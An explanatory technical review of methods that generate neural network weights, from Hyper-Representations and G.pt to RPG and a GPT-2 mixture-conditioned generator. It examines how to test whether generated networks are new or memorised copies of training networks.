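The limit also helps explain the results for unaligned ResNet-18s in DeepWeightFlow, which used this kind of compression. Every generated network was a weighted combination of the 100 training networks. Substantial blends of unaligned networks usually perform badly, but the generated networks averaged 93.5%, so most of them probably lay close to a single training network.

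## Training a generator of whole networks

The methods that shaped weight generation date from 2022 to 2024. The networks they generated are small by current standards and their accuracies are out of date, but newer generators still use most of the same components.

### Hyper-Representations: sampling compressed networks

*Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (Schürholt, Giró-i-Nieto and colleagues, 2022) used four zoos, one for each image dataset. Each zoo held 1,000 small CNNs that differed only in their random seed. For each zoo, the researchers trained an autoencoder on 700 of the networks, using their weights from epochs 21 to 25 and no images.

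An earlier version of the autoencoder rebuilt networks that did little better than guessing, because its loss was the squared difference between the original and rebuilt weights. Suppose the weights in one layer have a standard deviation of 1 and those in another have a standard deviation of 0.1. An error of 0.1 in a single weight adds 0.01 to the loss in either layer, but in the second layer it is as large as the typical variation between weights. The autoencoder can therefore replace every weight in the second layer with the average value and increase the loss very little, even though this is enough to make the whole network fail.

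Layer-wise loss normalisation fixes this by dividing the squared error in each layer l by the variance of that layer's weights:

loss = sum over layers of ‖rebuilt weights_l − original weights_l‖² / σ_l²

The same error of 0.1 now costs 0.01 in the first layer and 1 in the second.

To produce new networks, the researchers also needed a distribution over the codes. They estimated it from the codes of the most accurate 30% of networks using kernel density estimation, which places a narrow bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves. To sample each number in a new code, they took the corresponding number from the code of a randomly chosen network in this group and added a little noise. The decoder then turned the finished code into weights.

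This procedure treats the numbers in a code as independent, so a new code mixes pieces from many networks. The assumption is crude, but on handwritten digits the method beat the alternatives tested, including a generative adversarial network (an older kind of generator) trained on the codes.

The table gives average accuracies. Random guessing scores 10% on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Generated, no normalisation | Generated, with normalisation | With normalisation, after 25 epochs of fine-tuning | Trained from scratch for 50 epochs |
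|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 63.2% | 68.6% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% | 70.7% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 15.5% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 48.7% |
| Larger colour photographs (STL-10) | 12.7% | 19.7% | 38.1% | 39.0% |

Normalisation greatly improved the generated networks on the house-number dataset, but they were still far worse than trained ones. They were more useful as starting points for training. Since the autoencoder learned from networks that had already trained for up to 25 epochs, it is fair to compare the fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch for 50 epochs. The fine-tuned networks performed better on two datasets and equally well or slightly worse on the others. The networks trained from scratch may have performed worse because they started from an unusually wide range of random weights, which the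 researchers chose to make the zoo more varied.

The generated networks differed from one another in useful ways. Combining the predictions of 15 of them gave 77.6% accuracy on house numbers, more than a single fully trained network achieved.

### G.pt: requesting a loss

G.pt's training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a training run at random, then pick an earlier and a later checkpoint from it.
2. Add noise to the later weights.
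3. Give a transformer the noisy later weights, the noise level, the earlier weights and the loss of both checkpoints.
4. Train the transformer to output the later weights without the noise.

G.pt takes an untrained network, its current loss, and a lower target loss. It starts from noise and gradually produces new weights. The target can also be an error rate or a score on the pole-balancing task, neither of which gradient descent can optimise directly.

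Peebles and colleagues found that standard optimisers needed thousands of steps to match one G.pt update, but overtook it with enough steps. When they trained G.pt on only the first and last checkpoint of each run, leaving out the intermediate ones, the average test loss after one update rose from 0.2 to 0.32.

They also tested whether G.pt produces networks with the requested loss, by comparing 20 different requested losses with the losses achieved. G.pt models with fewer than 60 million parameters largely failed on new starting networks. Performance was still improving with size at the largest model, which had 858 million parameters, very large for a generator of CNNs with only two convolutional layers. More training data helped up to about 5 million checkpoints, with little gain beyond that.

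G.pt struggled to reach losses better than any in its training data, and the researchers had to train a separate G.pt model for each architecture, dataset and measure of performance. Most of the variety in its output came from the starting network. With the same starting network, different noise mainly changed the details of individual filters and their order.

### HyperDiffusion: weights that store shapes

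In HyperDiffusion, each network stores one 3D shape, so anyone can judge a generated set of weights by looking at the shape. Erkoç and colleagues worked directly on the raw weights, without an autoencoder. They divided each network's weights into eight tokens along layer boundaries, added noise, and trained a transformer to output the clean weights. To sample, they started with random weights and removed noise over as many as 500 steps. The partly cleaned weights often encoded no valid shape, even when the final weights did.

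The researchers compared the results with two generators of point clouds and one that builds shapes from small cubes. One test mixes generated and real shapes, then checks whether each shape's nearest neighbour comes from the same group. The ideal score is 50%, which means the neighbour is equally likely to come from either group. HyperDiffusion did better than all three rivals on this test for cars, chairs and airplanes, and it also matched a larger share of the real shapes. It did not consistently beat them on the distance from each real shape to the closest generated one. The researchers consider this measure less reliable because it is insensitive to low-quality results.

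The same method produced 16-frame animations of animals, with time as an extra input to each network. These results show that diffusion can work on raw weights, but the conditions were favourable because all the networks were small and shared a starting point.

### p-diff: 300 checkpoints from one run

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Diffusion*, generated weights that performed as well as trained ones. Their method, p-diff, needs only one training run. They trained a network until its accuracy stopped improving, then trained it for 300 more steps and saved a checkpoint after each one. By default, those extra steps changed only the last two normalisation layers.

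An autoencoder then compressed the saved layers into codes, and a diffusion model learned to generate such codes. Adding noise to the weights and the codes while training the autoencoder raised the average accuracy of the generated networks from 76.7% to 77.7% in one test. The researchers generated 200 sets of layers and inserted each into the frozen network. Collecting the data and training the generator usually took one to three hours on a single graphics processor.

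With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best generated network scored 77.9% and the original checkpoints scored 77.4%. On ImageNet, the scores were 70.4% and 69.5%.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The last two normalisation layers of a ResNet-18 contain only 2,048 of its roughly 11 million parameters, and the rest were already trained and kept frozen. Averaging the saved weights gave 77.7% and 70.3%, nearly the same as p-diff. Reporting the best of 200 networks also favours the generator slightly. All the checkpoints came from 300 consecutive steps, so p-diff modelled only a tiny region of weight space around one trained network.

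The researchers also generated complete networks, but limited memory restricted these to between 24,000 and 81,000 parameters. The generated networks' accuracy was again close to that of the originals. For example, a small generated vision transformer scored 73.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.4% for the original.

### SANE: one window at a time

The Hyper-Representations autoencoder takes in an entire network at once, so its memory use grows with the network. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) removes this limit with a method called SANE. SANE slices each layer by output channel, divides long slices into tokens of a fixed size, and trains the autoencoder on short windows of consecutive tokens, so the memory needed for training depends on the length of the window. A ResNet-18 becomes a sequence of about 50,000 tokens, and each window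 covers roughly 1% of it. When encoding or decoding a full network, SANE also includes some tokens from either side of each window so that neighbouring pieces fit together.

To generate a network, SANE needs a few existing ones, called prompt examples, which can be only partly trained. It fits a rough distribution to their codes and draws many samples from it. The researchers then test the decoded networks and keep the best. They can also fit a new distribution to these and sample again. This selection takes little compute because testing requires only forward passes.

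ResNet-18s generated this way scored 68.6% on CIFAR-10 without further training and 91.6% after 10 epochs of fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch scored 76.5% after 10 epochs and 92.1% after 50. The comparison at 10 epochs favors SANE because its networks completed a full learning-rate schedule in that time, while those trained from scratch were still early in theirs. The prompt examples had also already been trained for 25 epochs.

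On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the generated networks scored only 11.7% before fine-tuning. Schürholt and colleagues also generated Tiny-ImageNet networks with an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-100 networks. These scored 0.6% at first, about the level of random guessing, but their weights were a better starting point for training than random weights. After two epochs, the generated networks reached 61.0%, compared with 28.5% for randomly initialized ones.

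### D2NWG: weights for a given dataset

*Diffusion-Based Neural Network Weights Generation* (Soro, Andreis et al., 2024) introduces D2NWG, a weight generator that takes a dataset as input. One encoder turns a network's weights into a code. The other turns sample images from each class of a dataset into a single vector. Training moves this vector closer to the code of a network trained on the same dataset and further from the codes of other networks. A diffusion model then generates weight codes with the dataset vector as an extra input.

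In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a small image classifier on each of 30 datasets and trained D2NWG on the resulting weights. When they gave it the same datasets, the networks it generated averaged 69.5% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for the originals. Much of the gain came from the plant datasets, where accuracy rose from 63.7% to 71.4%. In eight of the ten subject areas, the two averages differed by about a point or less.

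Generation took 40 seconds, while the original training took six hours. But D2NWG could not have learned to generate these networks without that training, so it saves time only on later requests. Soro and colleagues describe the task as model retrieval.

New datasets were harder for D2NWG. The final classification layers it generated for a frozen ResNet-18 scored 60.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.5% for an earlier method. This version described datasets using features from CLIP, a model that links images and text. Without CLIP, the score was 33.0%. Complete networks generated for a dataset of 100 kinds of aircraft scored 1.43% after one epoch of fine-tuning, barely above the 1.0% of networks that started from random weights.

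They also applied D2NWG to language models, starting from a single pretrained model and modelling the weights in a quarter of its layers. They then sampled new weights for those layers and looked for samples that improved performance. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the score on a set of school science questions rose from 64.9% to 65.7%. Much of such a small gain could come from picking the best of many slightly altered models.

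### RPG: networks with up to 198 million weights

In *Scaling Up Parameter Generation*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) generated much larger complete networks with a recurrent diffusion method called RPG. They began with an experiment showing why weights can't be generated in separate pieces. Two small vision transformers scored 90.4% and 89.6% on CIFAR-10, but a hybrid with half its layers from each scored only 45.8%.

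RPG builds a network from tokens of several thousand weights each, in two stages:

1. A recurrent network goes through the token positions in order, carrying a running state from one to the next. For each position, it outputs a vector called a prototype, which describes the weights that belong there.
2. A diffusion model turns noise into the weights for each token, using the prototype as a guide.

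The running state keeps distant parts of the network compatible, and the diffusion model can stay small because it doesn't have to handle all the weights as one long vector. When the researchers removed the connection between positions, the generated networks performed no better than random guessing.

The training data for each architecture consisted of 50 checkpoints from fine-tuning a public ImageNet model. The table shows the results for ten generated networks of each architecture.

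| Network | Parameters | Original accuracy | Average of generated networks | Worst generated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 70.0% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| ViT-Base (vision transformer) | 86.6 million | 84.4% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Large (CNN) | 197.8 million | 85.8% | 85.5% | 85.2% |

RPG took about 1.3 minutes and 20 gigabytes of memory on one GPU to generate the weights of ConvNeXt-Large. It also generated a 113-million-parameter adapter for the language model LLaMA-7B. On each of seven reasoning tests, this adapter either beat the original or scored within a point of it.

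Token size was critical. ViT-Base scored 0.2% with tokens of 4,096 weights, 45.3% with 8,192 and 84.4% with 16,384. Larger networks therefore seem to need larger tokens, which use more memory.

RPG's recurrent network also receives a label that identifies one of the training checkpoints. The researchers added it to handle permutation symmetry, since it specifies which ordering of the units to produce. But the label also identifies which checkpoint to imitate, and a near-copy of that checkpoint would score just as well as a new network.

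### Sampling from a conditional distribution

These generators differ mainly in what they hold fixed and what they take as input. In their position paper, *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*, Wang and colleagues describe them all as sampling from

p(W | A, C, R)

where W is the set of weights (or a change to existing weights), A is the architecture, C is the task, dataset or user request, and R is the training recipe, such as the optimiser and the length of training. The vertical bar means "given".

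In p-diff, A, C and R are all fixed, so the generator learns only the variation within one run. G.pt keeps the architecture fixed but takes starting weights and a requested loss as input. D2NWG takes a dataset as input. If the architecture varies too, the generator must also determine where each weight belongs in the new network, which is a separate problem from choosing good values.

Most users would specify only the task and leave out the recipe. The generator then samples from a mixture:

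p(W | A, C) = sum over recipes R of p(R | A, C) × p(W | A, C, R)

If 90% of the suitable networks in the collection used one optimiser, about 90% of the samples should resemble networks trained with it.

### Hypernetworks and generated adapters

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Unlike a diffusion model, it usually gives only one output for each input. Some versions also take random noise as an input, so they can produce varied weights.

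The difference can matter because of permutation symmetry. Suppose the training data contain both orderings of the two-unit network discussed earlier, with the same task description. A hypernetwork that minimises squared error will output the average of the two orderings, which is useless, whereas a diffusion model can generate either working version.

A hypernetwork can avoid this by training on the task itself. The training program runs the generated network on examples and backpropagates the loss to the hypernetwork, which can then converge on one good solution. This requires task data, whereas Hyper-Representations and HyperDiffusion train their generators on weights alone.

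"Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures" (Knyazev et al., 2021) trains a hypernetwork on a million network designs. The hypernetwork can predict all 24 million weights of a ResNet-50 in a single forward pass. The resulting network scores 60% on CIFAR-10 without any training of its own, which is remarkable but far below what ordinary training achieves.

Hypernetworks have been more successful with adapters, which change an already capable model. HyperDreamBooth adapts an image generator to a particular person's face in about 20 seconds, 25 times as fast as the fine-tuning method it replaces. Text-to-LoRA turns a written task description into a LoRA adapter for a language model such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Drag-and-Drop LLMs produces an adapter in seconds from a small batch of example prompts without answers. Wang and colleagues report that these adapters often match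 or exceed ordinary fine-tuning, even on tasks absent from the generator's training data.

The largest example given is HY-WU. For each input, its 8.1-billion-parameter generator produces a new adapter with 720 million parameters, which modifies an 80-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images.

Diffusion models can also generate adapters from descriptions. Soro and colleagues trained D2NWG on adapters for RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using written descriptions of six language tasks. The best five generated adapters for each task averaged 85.3 across the tasks, compared with 85.2 for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The training adapters came from the same six tasks, so this result doesn't measure how well the method handles new tasks.

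### Choosing what to generate

For someone who wants a model adapted to many tasks, an adapter is usually the better target. It has far fewer numbers than the full model, and the frozen base model already does most of the work. The base also keeps the main hidden units in a fixed order. Adapters do have a symmetry of their own, because a LoRA change is the product of two matrices, B and A, and

BA = (BQ)(Q⁻¹A)

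for any invertible matrix Q of the right size. Many different pairs of matrices therefore describe the same change. Adapters are also less useful for studying how networks form, since they contain only the changes made to one existing network. That question calls for a generator of whole networks.

Raw weights are a reasonable choice for small networks, as HyperDiffusion showed, and they avoid decoder errors. Compressed codes save memory and speed up training, but the quality of the generated network then depends on how well the decoder rebuilds each layer. RPG generates raw weights one token at a time, which avoids compressing the network, but it still has to model the connections between tokens.

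An unconditional generator is enough for sampling more networks of one kind. A conditional generator lets the user request a particular task or level of performance, but it needs reliably labeled training networks, and enough of them to cover the range of requests. G.pt had difficulty going beyond the losses in its training data, so unusual requests may work poorly.

It is also worth checking whether a generator would save any time. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) gives timings for two sets of networks. In one, training a network from scratch takes 86 seconds and generating one takes 3.6 seconds, when generating in batches of 100. But training the generator took 60 hours on eight graphics processors. The number of networks needed to recover that time is

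(60 × 3,600) / (86 − 3.6) ≈ 2,600

In the other, each network takes 4 seconds to train and 0.22 seconds to generate, and the generator took 12 hours to train on four processors. It would have to generate about 11,400 networks to save that much time. Neither estimate includes the time spent collecting the training networks, so speed alone is a poor reason to generate networks this small. An optional refinement step brings the total per network to 25 seconds and 0.9 seconds respectively.

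### The case for generating weights

In their position paper, Wang and colleagues argue that weights have enough structure for generators to learn. Networks can often train successfully within a small subspace of all possible weights, and many changes to a trained network barely affect its performance. Gradient descent also favours some solutions over others, so good weights should be concentrated in particular regions. Paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks, but Wang and colleagues point out that knowing that such paths exist isn't enough to sample a network with a desired property.

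Wang and colleagues argue that developers repeatedly fine-tune the same large models for slightly different purposes, so a generator could learn from those earlier runs and replace many later ones with a single forward pass. They say weight generation can be valuable by replacing small, frequent jobs such as personalisation, in response to the objection that it will matter only when it beats gradient descent at training a complete large model. They also distinguish it from meta-learning (learning how to learn new tasks) and model merging, which some objectors say it merely renames. They answer that meta-learning still ends in further training for each task, and that merging usually combines only a few compatible models with simple arithmetic.

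This case is strongest for adapters, where repeated fine-tuning is common and there are relatively few weights to generate, and weaker for complete networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most generated networks only match networks from well-tuned training, and they want future tests to compare generators with simple alternatives such as retrieving the nearest stored network or averaging several.

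They consider adapter generation the most mature area and describe full networks of 10 million to 200 million parameters as increasingly competitive. Much of the evidence for the larger networks comes from RPG, which two of the three authors also worked on. They regard generating weights for unfamiliar architectures, and complete models at the scale of today's leading systems, as open problems. They think more computing power alone will not be enough, because generators still have trouble with symmetry, dependencies between distant layers, and collections of networks trained in very different ways.

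## Checking whether generated networks are new or copied

High accuracy is weak evidence that a generator has learned anything general about weights. A program that stored p-diff's 300 training checkpoints and returned one at random would score about 77% on CIFAR-100, within about a point of p-diff. Researchers can tell whether a generated network is new only by comparing it with the networks the generator trained on.

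### Distance to the nearest training network

The most direct test measures the distance from a generated set of weights to the nearest set in the training data. This distance is usually compared with the distance from each training network to its own nearest neighbour in the training data. A generated network that is much closer to a training network than the training networks are to one another is probably a copy.

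*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) instead compares the two training examples nearest to each sample. The sample counts as memorised if

‖sample − nearest‖² ≤ c · ‖sample − second nearest‖²

where c is a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1, a sample 2 units from one training network and 10 units from the next counts as memorised, because 4 is less than 0.1 × 100. This rule works better for separate training runs than for checkpoints from one run. When consecutive checkpoints are nearly identical, a near-copy of one is also close to the next, so the rule can miss it.

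Permutation symmetry can also hide copies, so researchers have to search the possible orders of the hidden units or align the two networks before comparing them.

A three-sample version of the test adds real examples that the generator never saw. It compares how far these examples and the generated samples are from the training set, and summarises the result in a score, Z_U. A strongly negative score means the generated samples are closer to the training set than the unseen examples are, which indicates copying. A strongly positive score means they are further away, which indicates a poor fit. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) applied this test to generators of 3D shapes and found that earlier models copied heavily, while recent ones had scores around zero.

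### Overlap of errors

Two networks with different weights can still behave alike, so researchers also compare the networks' behavior. Wang and colleagues proposed error similarity for this in their work on p-diff. If one network misclassifies images 3, 8, 15 and 20 and another misclassifies 8, 15 and 31, they share two of the five misclassified images, so their similarity is 0.4. A generated network's score is its highest similarity to any training network, and a lower score means its behavior is more novel.

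Comparing the networks' errors is more informative than comparing all their predictions. Two networks with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of the images because both are usually right. But a damaged network also makes unusual errors, so low error similarity suggests that a generated network is new only if its accuracy stays high.

### Noise, averages and retrieval

Adding random noise to a network from the generator's training set takes little compute and produces a network that differs from those in the set. More noise lowers both the network's accuracy and its similarity to the original, so a useful generator should produce more accurate networks than noise does at the same similarity. Averaging the weights of several networks from the training set also produces a new network with little compute, and it works well when those networks come from the same training run or share a starting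 point.

If the generator takes a request, such as a task or a training mixture, a third option is to retrieve the stored network that best matches the request. A generator that beats none of these options adds little to the collection.

### Four generators, mostly copying

Zeng and colleagues applied these tests to Hyper-Representations, G.pt, HyperDiffusion and p-diff, using one main setting for each. For G.pt, they searched every ordering of the hidden units for the closest match. For Hyper-Representations, they compared generated networks with the autoencoder's reconstructions of the training networks, because the autoencoder changes every network that passes through it.

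The table gives average distances to the nearest training network, along with the share of test images on which a network and its nearest training network make the same prediction. HyperDiffusion's networks store shapes, so they have no predictions to compare.

| Generator | Distance, training networks | Distance, generated networks | Same predictions, training networks | Same predictions, generated networks |
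|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 | 75.6% | 98.5% |
| G.pt | 3.64 | 2.25 | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 | – | – |
| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 | 91.4% | 93.5% |

In the clearest result, 94.4% of HyperDiffusion's samples lay within a distance of 10 of some training network, while every pair of training networks was more than 50 apart. The generated airplanes looked like their nearest training airplanes except in small details such as the edges of the wings. Some samples lay further away, but the furthest decoded to a degraded shape, so its distance came from poor quality.

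Zeng and colleagues also measured how much of the training data the generators reproduced. After 20,000 samples, HyperDiffusion had reproduced all but 129 of its 2,749 training networks. After 50,000 samples, G.pt had reproduced a little over half of its 10,228 final training checkpoints. These generators are large enough to store their training data. HyperDiffusion has 1.4 billion parameters, about 14 times the number of values in its training set, and for Hyper-Representations the ratio is about 31.

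Zeng and colleagues also compared the generated networks with copies of training networks that had noise added. At the same similarity to the training networks, the noisy copies were often at least as accurate as networks from G.pt and Hyper-Representations. For HyperDiffusion, they compared the shapes stored in the networks and found no significant difference in quality or novelty between generated networks and noisy copies.

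The G.pt result comes from a narrower test than the others. The researchers tested the model only with requests for zero loss, which push it towards finished networks, and compared its output with final checkpoints. Requests for intermediate losses might produce more varied networks.

### The exception of p-diff

Wang and colleagues originally concluded that p-diff was not merely memorising. At a given similarity to the training checkpoints, its networks were more accurate than noisy copies of those checkpoints. p-diff mostly memorised when trained on only 10 checkpoints, but similarity fell as they added more, and levelled off at about 300 checkpoints. Three members of the team later worked on the study by Zeng and colleagues, which confirmed the advantage over noisy copies but found a simpler explanation for it.

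Individual weights in the generated networks clustered around the average of the training values, so the researchers tried two simple substitutes for p-diff. One averaged 16 randomly chosen checkpoints, and the other fitted a separate bell curve to each weight and sampled from it, ignoring any connection between weights. Both produced networks with about the same accuracy and error similarity as p-diff's. Averaging checkpoints fine-tuned from the same model often improves accuracy, which would also explain why p-diff's networks slightly outperformed the checkpoints it was trained on.

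The distances in the table make p-diff look more original than it is, because its training checkpoints come from consecutive steps of one run. Zeng and colleagues trained 20 networks of the same kind from separate random starts, and each was on average 44.1 from its nearest neighbour. A sample 5.4 from the nearest checkpoint is therefore much closer to it than separately trained networks are to each other, even though 5.4 is large compared with the distances between checkpoints in that single run. P-diff seems to blend checkpoints within a tiny region.

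### Attempts to stop the copying

Image generators copy less when developers shorten their training, shrink them or regularise them, so Zeng and colleagues tried all three on the other generators. They trained for half or a third of the usual time, changed the generators' depth and width, randomly switched off some units during training (dropout), and added noise to the weights used as training data.

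Most changes made little difference to novelty, and the few that increased it also reduced quality. Removing layers from G.pt raised the average distance to the nearest training network from 2.25 to 3.70, about the same as the distance between real networks, but accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6%. A narrower HyperDiffusion model raised the distance from 7.0 to 22.5, still far below the 109.5 between training networks, and produced worse shapes. Training Hyper-Representations for a third of the time cut accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8% without increasing novelty.

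Zeng and colleagues note that these four methods don't represent the whole field. Their results show that copying was common among prominent early methods and that the usual remedies failed, but later generators need to be tested separately.

### Why sparse data invite copying

The training objective rewards copying. A flow-matching generator's loss uses only the training examples, so a generator that minimised it perfectly would reproduce the training set. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) states that the exact minimiser of the diffusion training loss also reproduces only training examples.

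Widely separated examples make this worse. Suppose two training networks are 50 units apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. When the mixture is 90% noise and 10% data, the mixtures made from each network are centred 0.1 × 50 = 5 units apart. The noise along the line between the centres has a standard deviation of 0.9, so they are 5.6 standard deviations apart, and nearly every mixture can be matched to the network it came from. A generator that fits the training data exactly therefore settles on one training network almost at the start, and the remaining steps only fill in that network's details.

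If the training examples were close together, many of them would influence each prediction until late in the generation process. A generator could then reduce its loss by learning what neighbouring examples have in common, and what it learned would also apply to points between them.

A real generator never fits its objective perfectly, and *Provable Separations* explains why this can help prevent copying. The exact minimiser of the objective copies the training data, and representing it requires a neural network that grows with the number of training examples. A well-behaved true distribution has a more compact representation. However, a generator that is large for its dataset can still learn the exact minimiser. The analysis also shows that, for clusters of well-separated data, the true distribution has a higher training loss than the exact minimiser. This gap grows with the number of dimensions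 and the spread inside each cluster, and even a fairly large dataset may not close it. A powerful optimiser will then tend to move towards copying.

The flexibility of the generator matters as well. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) analyses linear generators, which are much more rigid than neural networks. In very high dimensions, the average overlap between a sample and its closest training example, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about

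√(2 log n / n)

for n examples without regularisation. That is 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. A linear generator thus stops copying quite early, even when the data are sparse, but it can capture only simple distributions.

The number of examples can't be the whole explanation either. Zeng and colleagues trained a standard image diffusion model on 2,749 photographs of flowers, as many examples as HyperDiffusion had, and it generated new images. When trained on 100 or 500 photographs, it often reproduced its training images or their mirror images.

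A generative model may need more examples of weights than of images because weights vary in more ways. Zeng and colleagues estimated how many independent numbers it would take to describe each kind of data. Depending on a setting of the method, the estimates ranged from 7 to 12 for images of handwritten digits and from 56 to 86 for the weights of networks trained on those digits. They say they haven't shown that this difference causes the copying.

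### Replies from newer generators

Some newer methods train on more varied collections of networks. Gupta and colleagues trained DeepWeightFlow on networks from separate random starts, partly because of Zeng and colleagues' criticism, but 100 networks per task was still a sparse set of examples.

*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* uses up to 100,000 independently trained networks and a generator that respects permutation symmetry by design. It also proposes a more demanding test. The researchers record each generated network's accuracy, its highest error similarity to a training network, and its highest weight similarity to a training network after alignment. They do the same for the training networks, leaving out each network's comparison with itself, and measure how far apart the two sets of results are. The test catches copies, which are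 too similar to the training networks, as well as broken networks, which are too different or too inaccurate. The generated networks matched the statistics of independently trained networks much more closely than networks from earlier methods did. This is good evidence against plain copying, although the networks are small.

RPG's ordinary results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that its networks balanced accuracy and error similarity better than noisy copies or interpolations did. But the 50 checkpoints used to train each generator probably lie close together, and they say that giving RPG an existing checkpoint's label serves to "replicate or perturb" known weights. When the checkpoints came from three or ten separate runs, RPG failed completely without these labels.

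### RPG on unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues therefore tested RPG on tasks for which its training data contained no networks. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photographs, such as ships and cats. Each task divides the classes into two groups, and a string of ten zeros and ones records which group each class is in. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strings, 1,022 remain after removing the two that put every class in the same group. The researchers trained small vision transformers for all 1,022 tasks, trained RPG on the networks for 1,002 of them, and used it to generate ten networks for each of the other 20.

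On the 20 unseen tasks, the ordinarily trained networks averaged 97.2% accuracy and RPG's averaged 90.0%, ranging from 79.2% on the hardest task to 95.8% on the easiest. The paper's main table makes the results look stronger because it covers only ten of the tasks and gives only the best of the ten networks for each. The generated networks averaged 93.2% on those ten tasks and 86.8% on the rest.

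A score of 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly every unseen task has close relatives among the seen ones. Changing one digit of the string moves a single class to the other group. A copied network for such a neighbouring task would still be right about most images in nine classes and wrong about most images in the tenth. If it was 97.2% accurate on its own task, it would score about

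0.9 × 97.2% + 0.1 × 2.8% ≈ 88%

on the new one. Wang and colleagues did not include this comparison, and RPG's average is only two points higher.

Even so, the results on individual tasks suggest that RPG did more than copy. A network for a neighbouring task can't score much above 90%, because it puts a tenth of the images in the wrong group. RPG's networks averaged more than 90% on 12 of the 20 tasks, and about 94% or more on six of them. For those tasks, RPG must have combined information from several training networks. On four other tasks, its networks scored lower than a copy was estimated to score.

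### Asking for a language model with a new training mixture

The GPT-2 zoo allows a better test. Its models differ in the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics, books and French in the last part of their training. Biggs and colleagues trained a flow-matching generator that takes these five proportions as input and produces 50 numbers, which a decoder turns into a complete language model.

The zoo has 85 mixtures at each size. For each one, the researchers trained a new generator without any models of that mixture, then requested that mixture from the generator. The generator has about 51,000 parameters and trains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, so repeating this 85 times was practical.

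They then loaded the generated weights into GPT-2 and measured perplexity on each of the five kinds of text. The error for one kind is

100 × |generated perplexity / real perplexity − 1|

where the real perplexity comes from the zoo's own model for that mixture. A generated model with a perplexity of 21, where the real one has 20, has an error of 5%. The table gives the average over the five kinds of text and all 85 mixtures.

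| Source of the model | 51 million parameters | 124 million | 355 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real model with the same mixture | 1.01% | 1.09% | 0.97% |
| The real model, compressed to 50 numbers | 1.80% | 1.93% | 2.46% |
| Generator | 4.05% | 4.17% | 5.11% |
| Real model with the nearest mixture | 5.75% | 5.79% | 6.01% |
| Quadratic formula fitted to the mixtures | 6.54% | 7.27% | 7.88% |
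| Average of the zoo, ignoring the mixture | 12.43% | 12.66% | 13.57% |
| Shared trunk, with no further training | 12.72% | 11.48% | 11.42% |

The first row shows how much real models with the same mixture differ from one another, so no method could be expected to do much better. The generator falls well short of that level, but it beats retrieval on average at all three sizes, even though retrieval uses real models and the generator's models pass through the compression, which alone causes an error of about 2%.

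### Why a copier cannot beat retrieval

A generator that had only memorised its training models could at best tie with retrieval. When asked for a mixture missing from its training data, it could only return a stored model. If it returned the model with the nearest mixture, as retrieval does, it would have the same error. If it returned a model with a more distant mixture, it would usually do worse. Biggs and colleagues also kept retrieval from using any model they had withheld from the generator, so neither method had an advantage there.

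The argument depends on the nearest mixture usually giving the best match. Biggs and colleagues measure nearness by adding up the differences between the proportions, and a copier with a better rule for choosing could conceivably win by a little. The argument also rules out only copying, not blending. The comparison doesn't include an average of the two or three nearest models, which would be a natural baseline. Blending works unusually well in this zoo. At the smallest size, the midpoint between two models trained on different kinds of text had a lower loss than either model in 18 of 20 pairs.

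Other measurements also indicate that the generator responds to the request. The researchers made 41 requests along a path from an equal mixture to pure French. Retrieval returned five different models, with a jump in perplexity at each change, while the generator returned 41 different models whose perplexity changed smoothly. On mixtures of several kinds of text, the generated models' next-token predictions also differed from the real model's less often than the retrieved models' did (13.2% of the time compared with 16.8% at the smallest size).

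Biggs and colleagues also used the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards samples for being near the real result and for having a realistic spread:

score = average |sample − real| − ½ × average |sample − another sample|

Lower scores are better. If the real value is 20, and half the samples are 19 and half are 21, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A generator that always produced 21 would score 1. The actual generator scored between 3.1 and 3.5, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 for sampling from the whole zoo regardless of mixture. It scored better than this baseline on at least 82 of the 85 mixtures at every size.

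Direct tests for copying were less decisive. In eight runs of the three-sample test, Z_U never fell below −3, the researchers' threshold for copying. But each run had only four to nine held-out models, and two runs at the largest size indicated a poor fit instead. The generated codes were also somewhat closer to the training codes than the training codes were to one another, with distance ratios between 0.73 and 0.94. They were far from the near-duplicates that Zeng and colleagues found, but their closeness suggests some bias towards the training data.

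### How far the GPT-2 result goes

Biggs and colleagues fitted the compression to the held-out models as well, so those models were not completely hidden. Errors would probably be higher for a new mixture, because there would be no such model to include in the fitting. Retrieval gets no help from the compression, so the comparison somewhat favours the generator.

The models also share the first 85% of their training, so the generator only has to predict the effect of the last 15%. The trunk alone comes within about 11% to 13% of the real models' perplexities, so a generator with an error of 4% or 5% closes a little over half to two-thirds of that gap. The result gives little evidence about whether a generator could produce language models from separate random starts.

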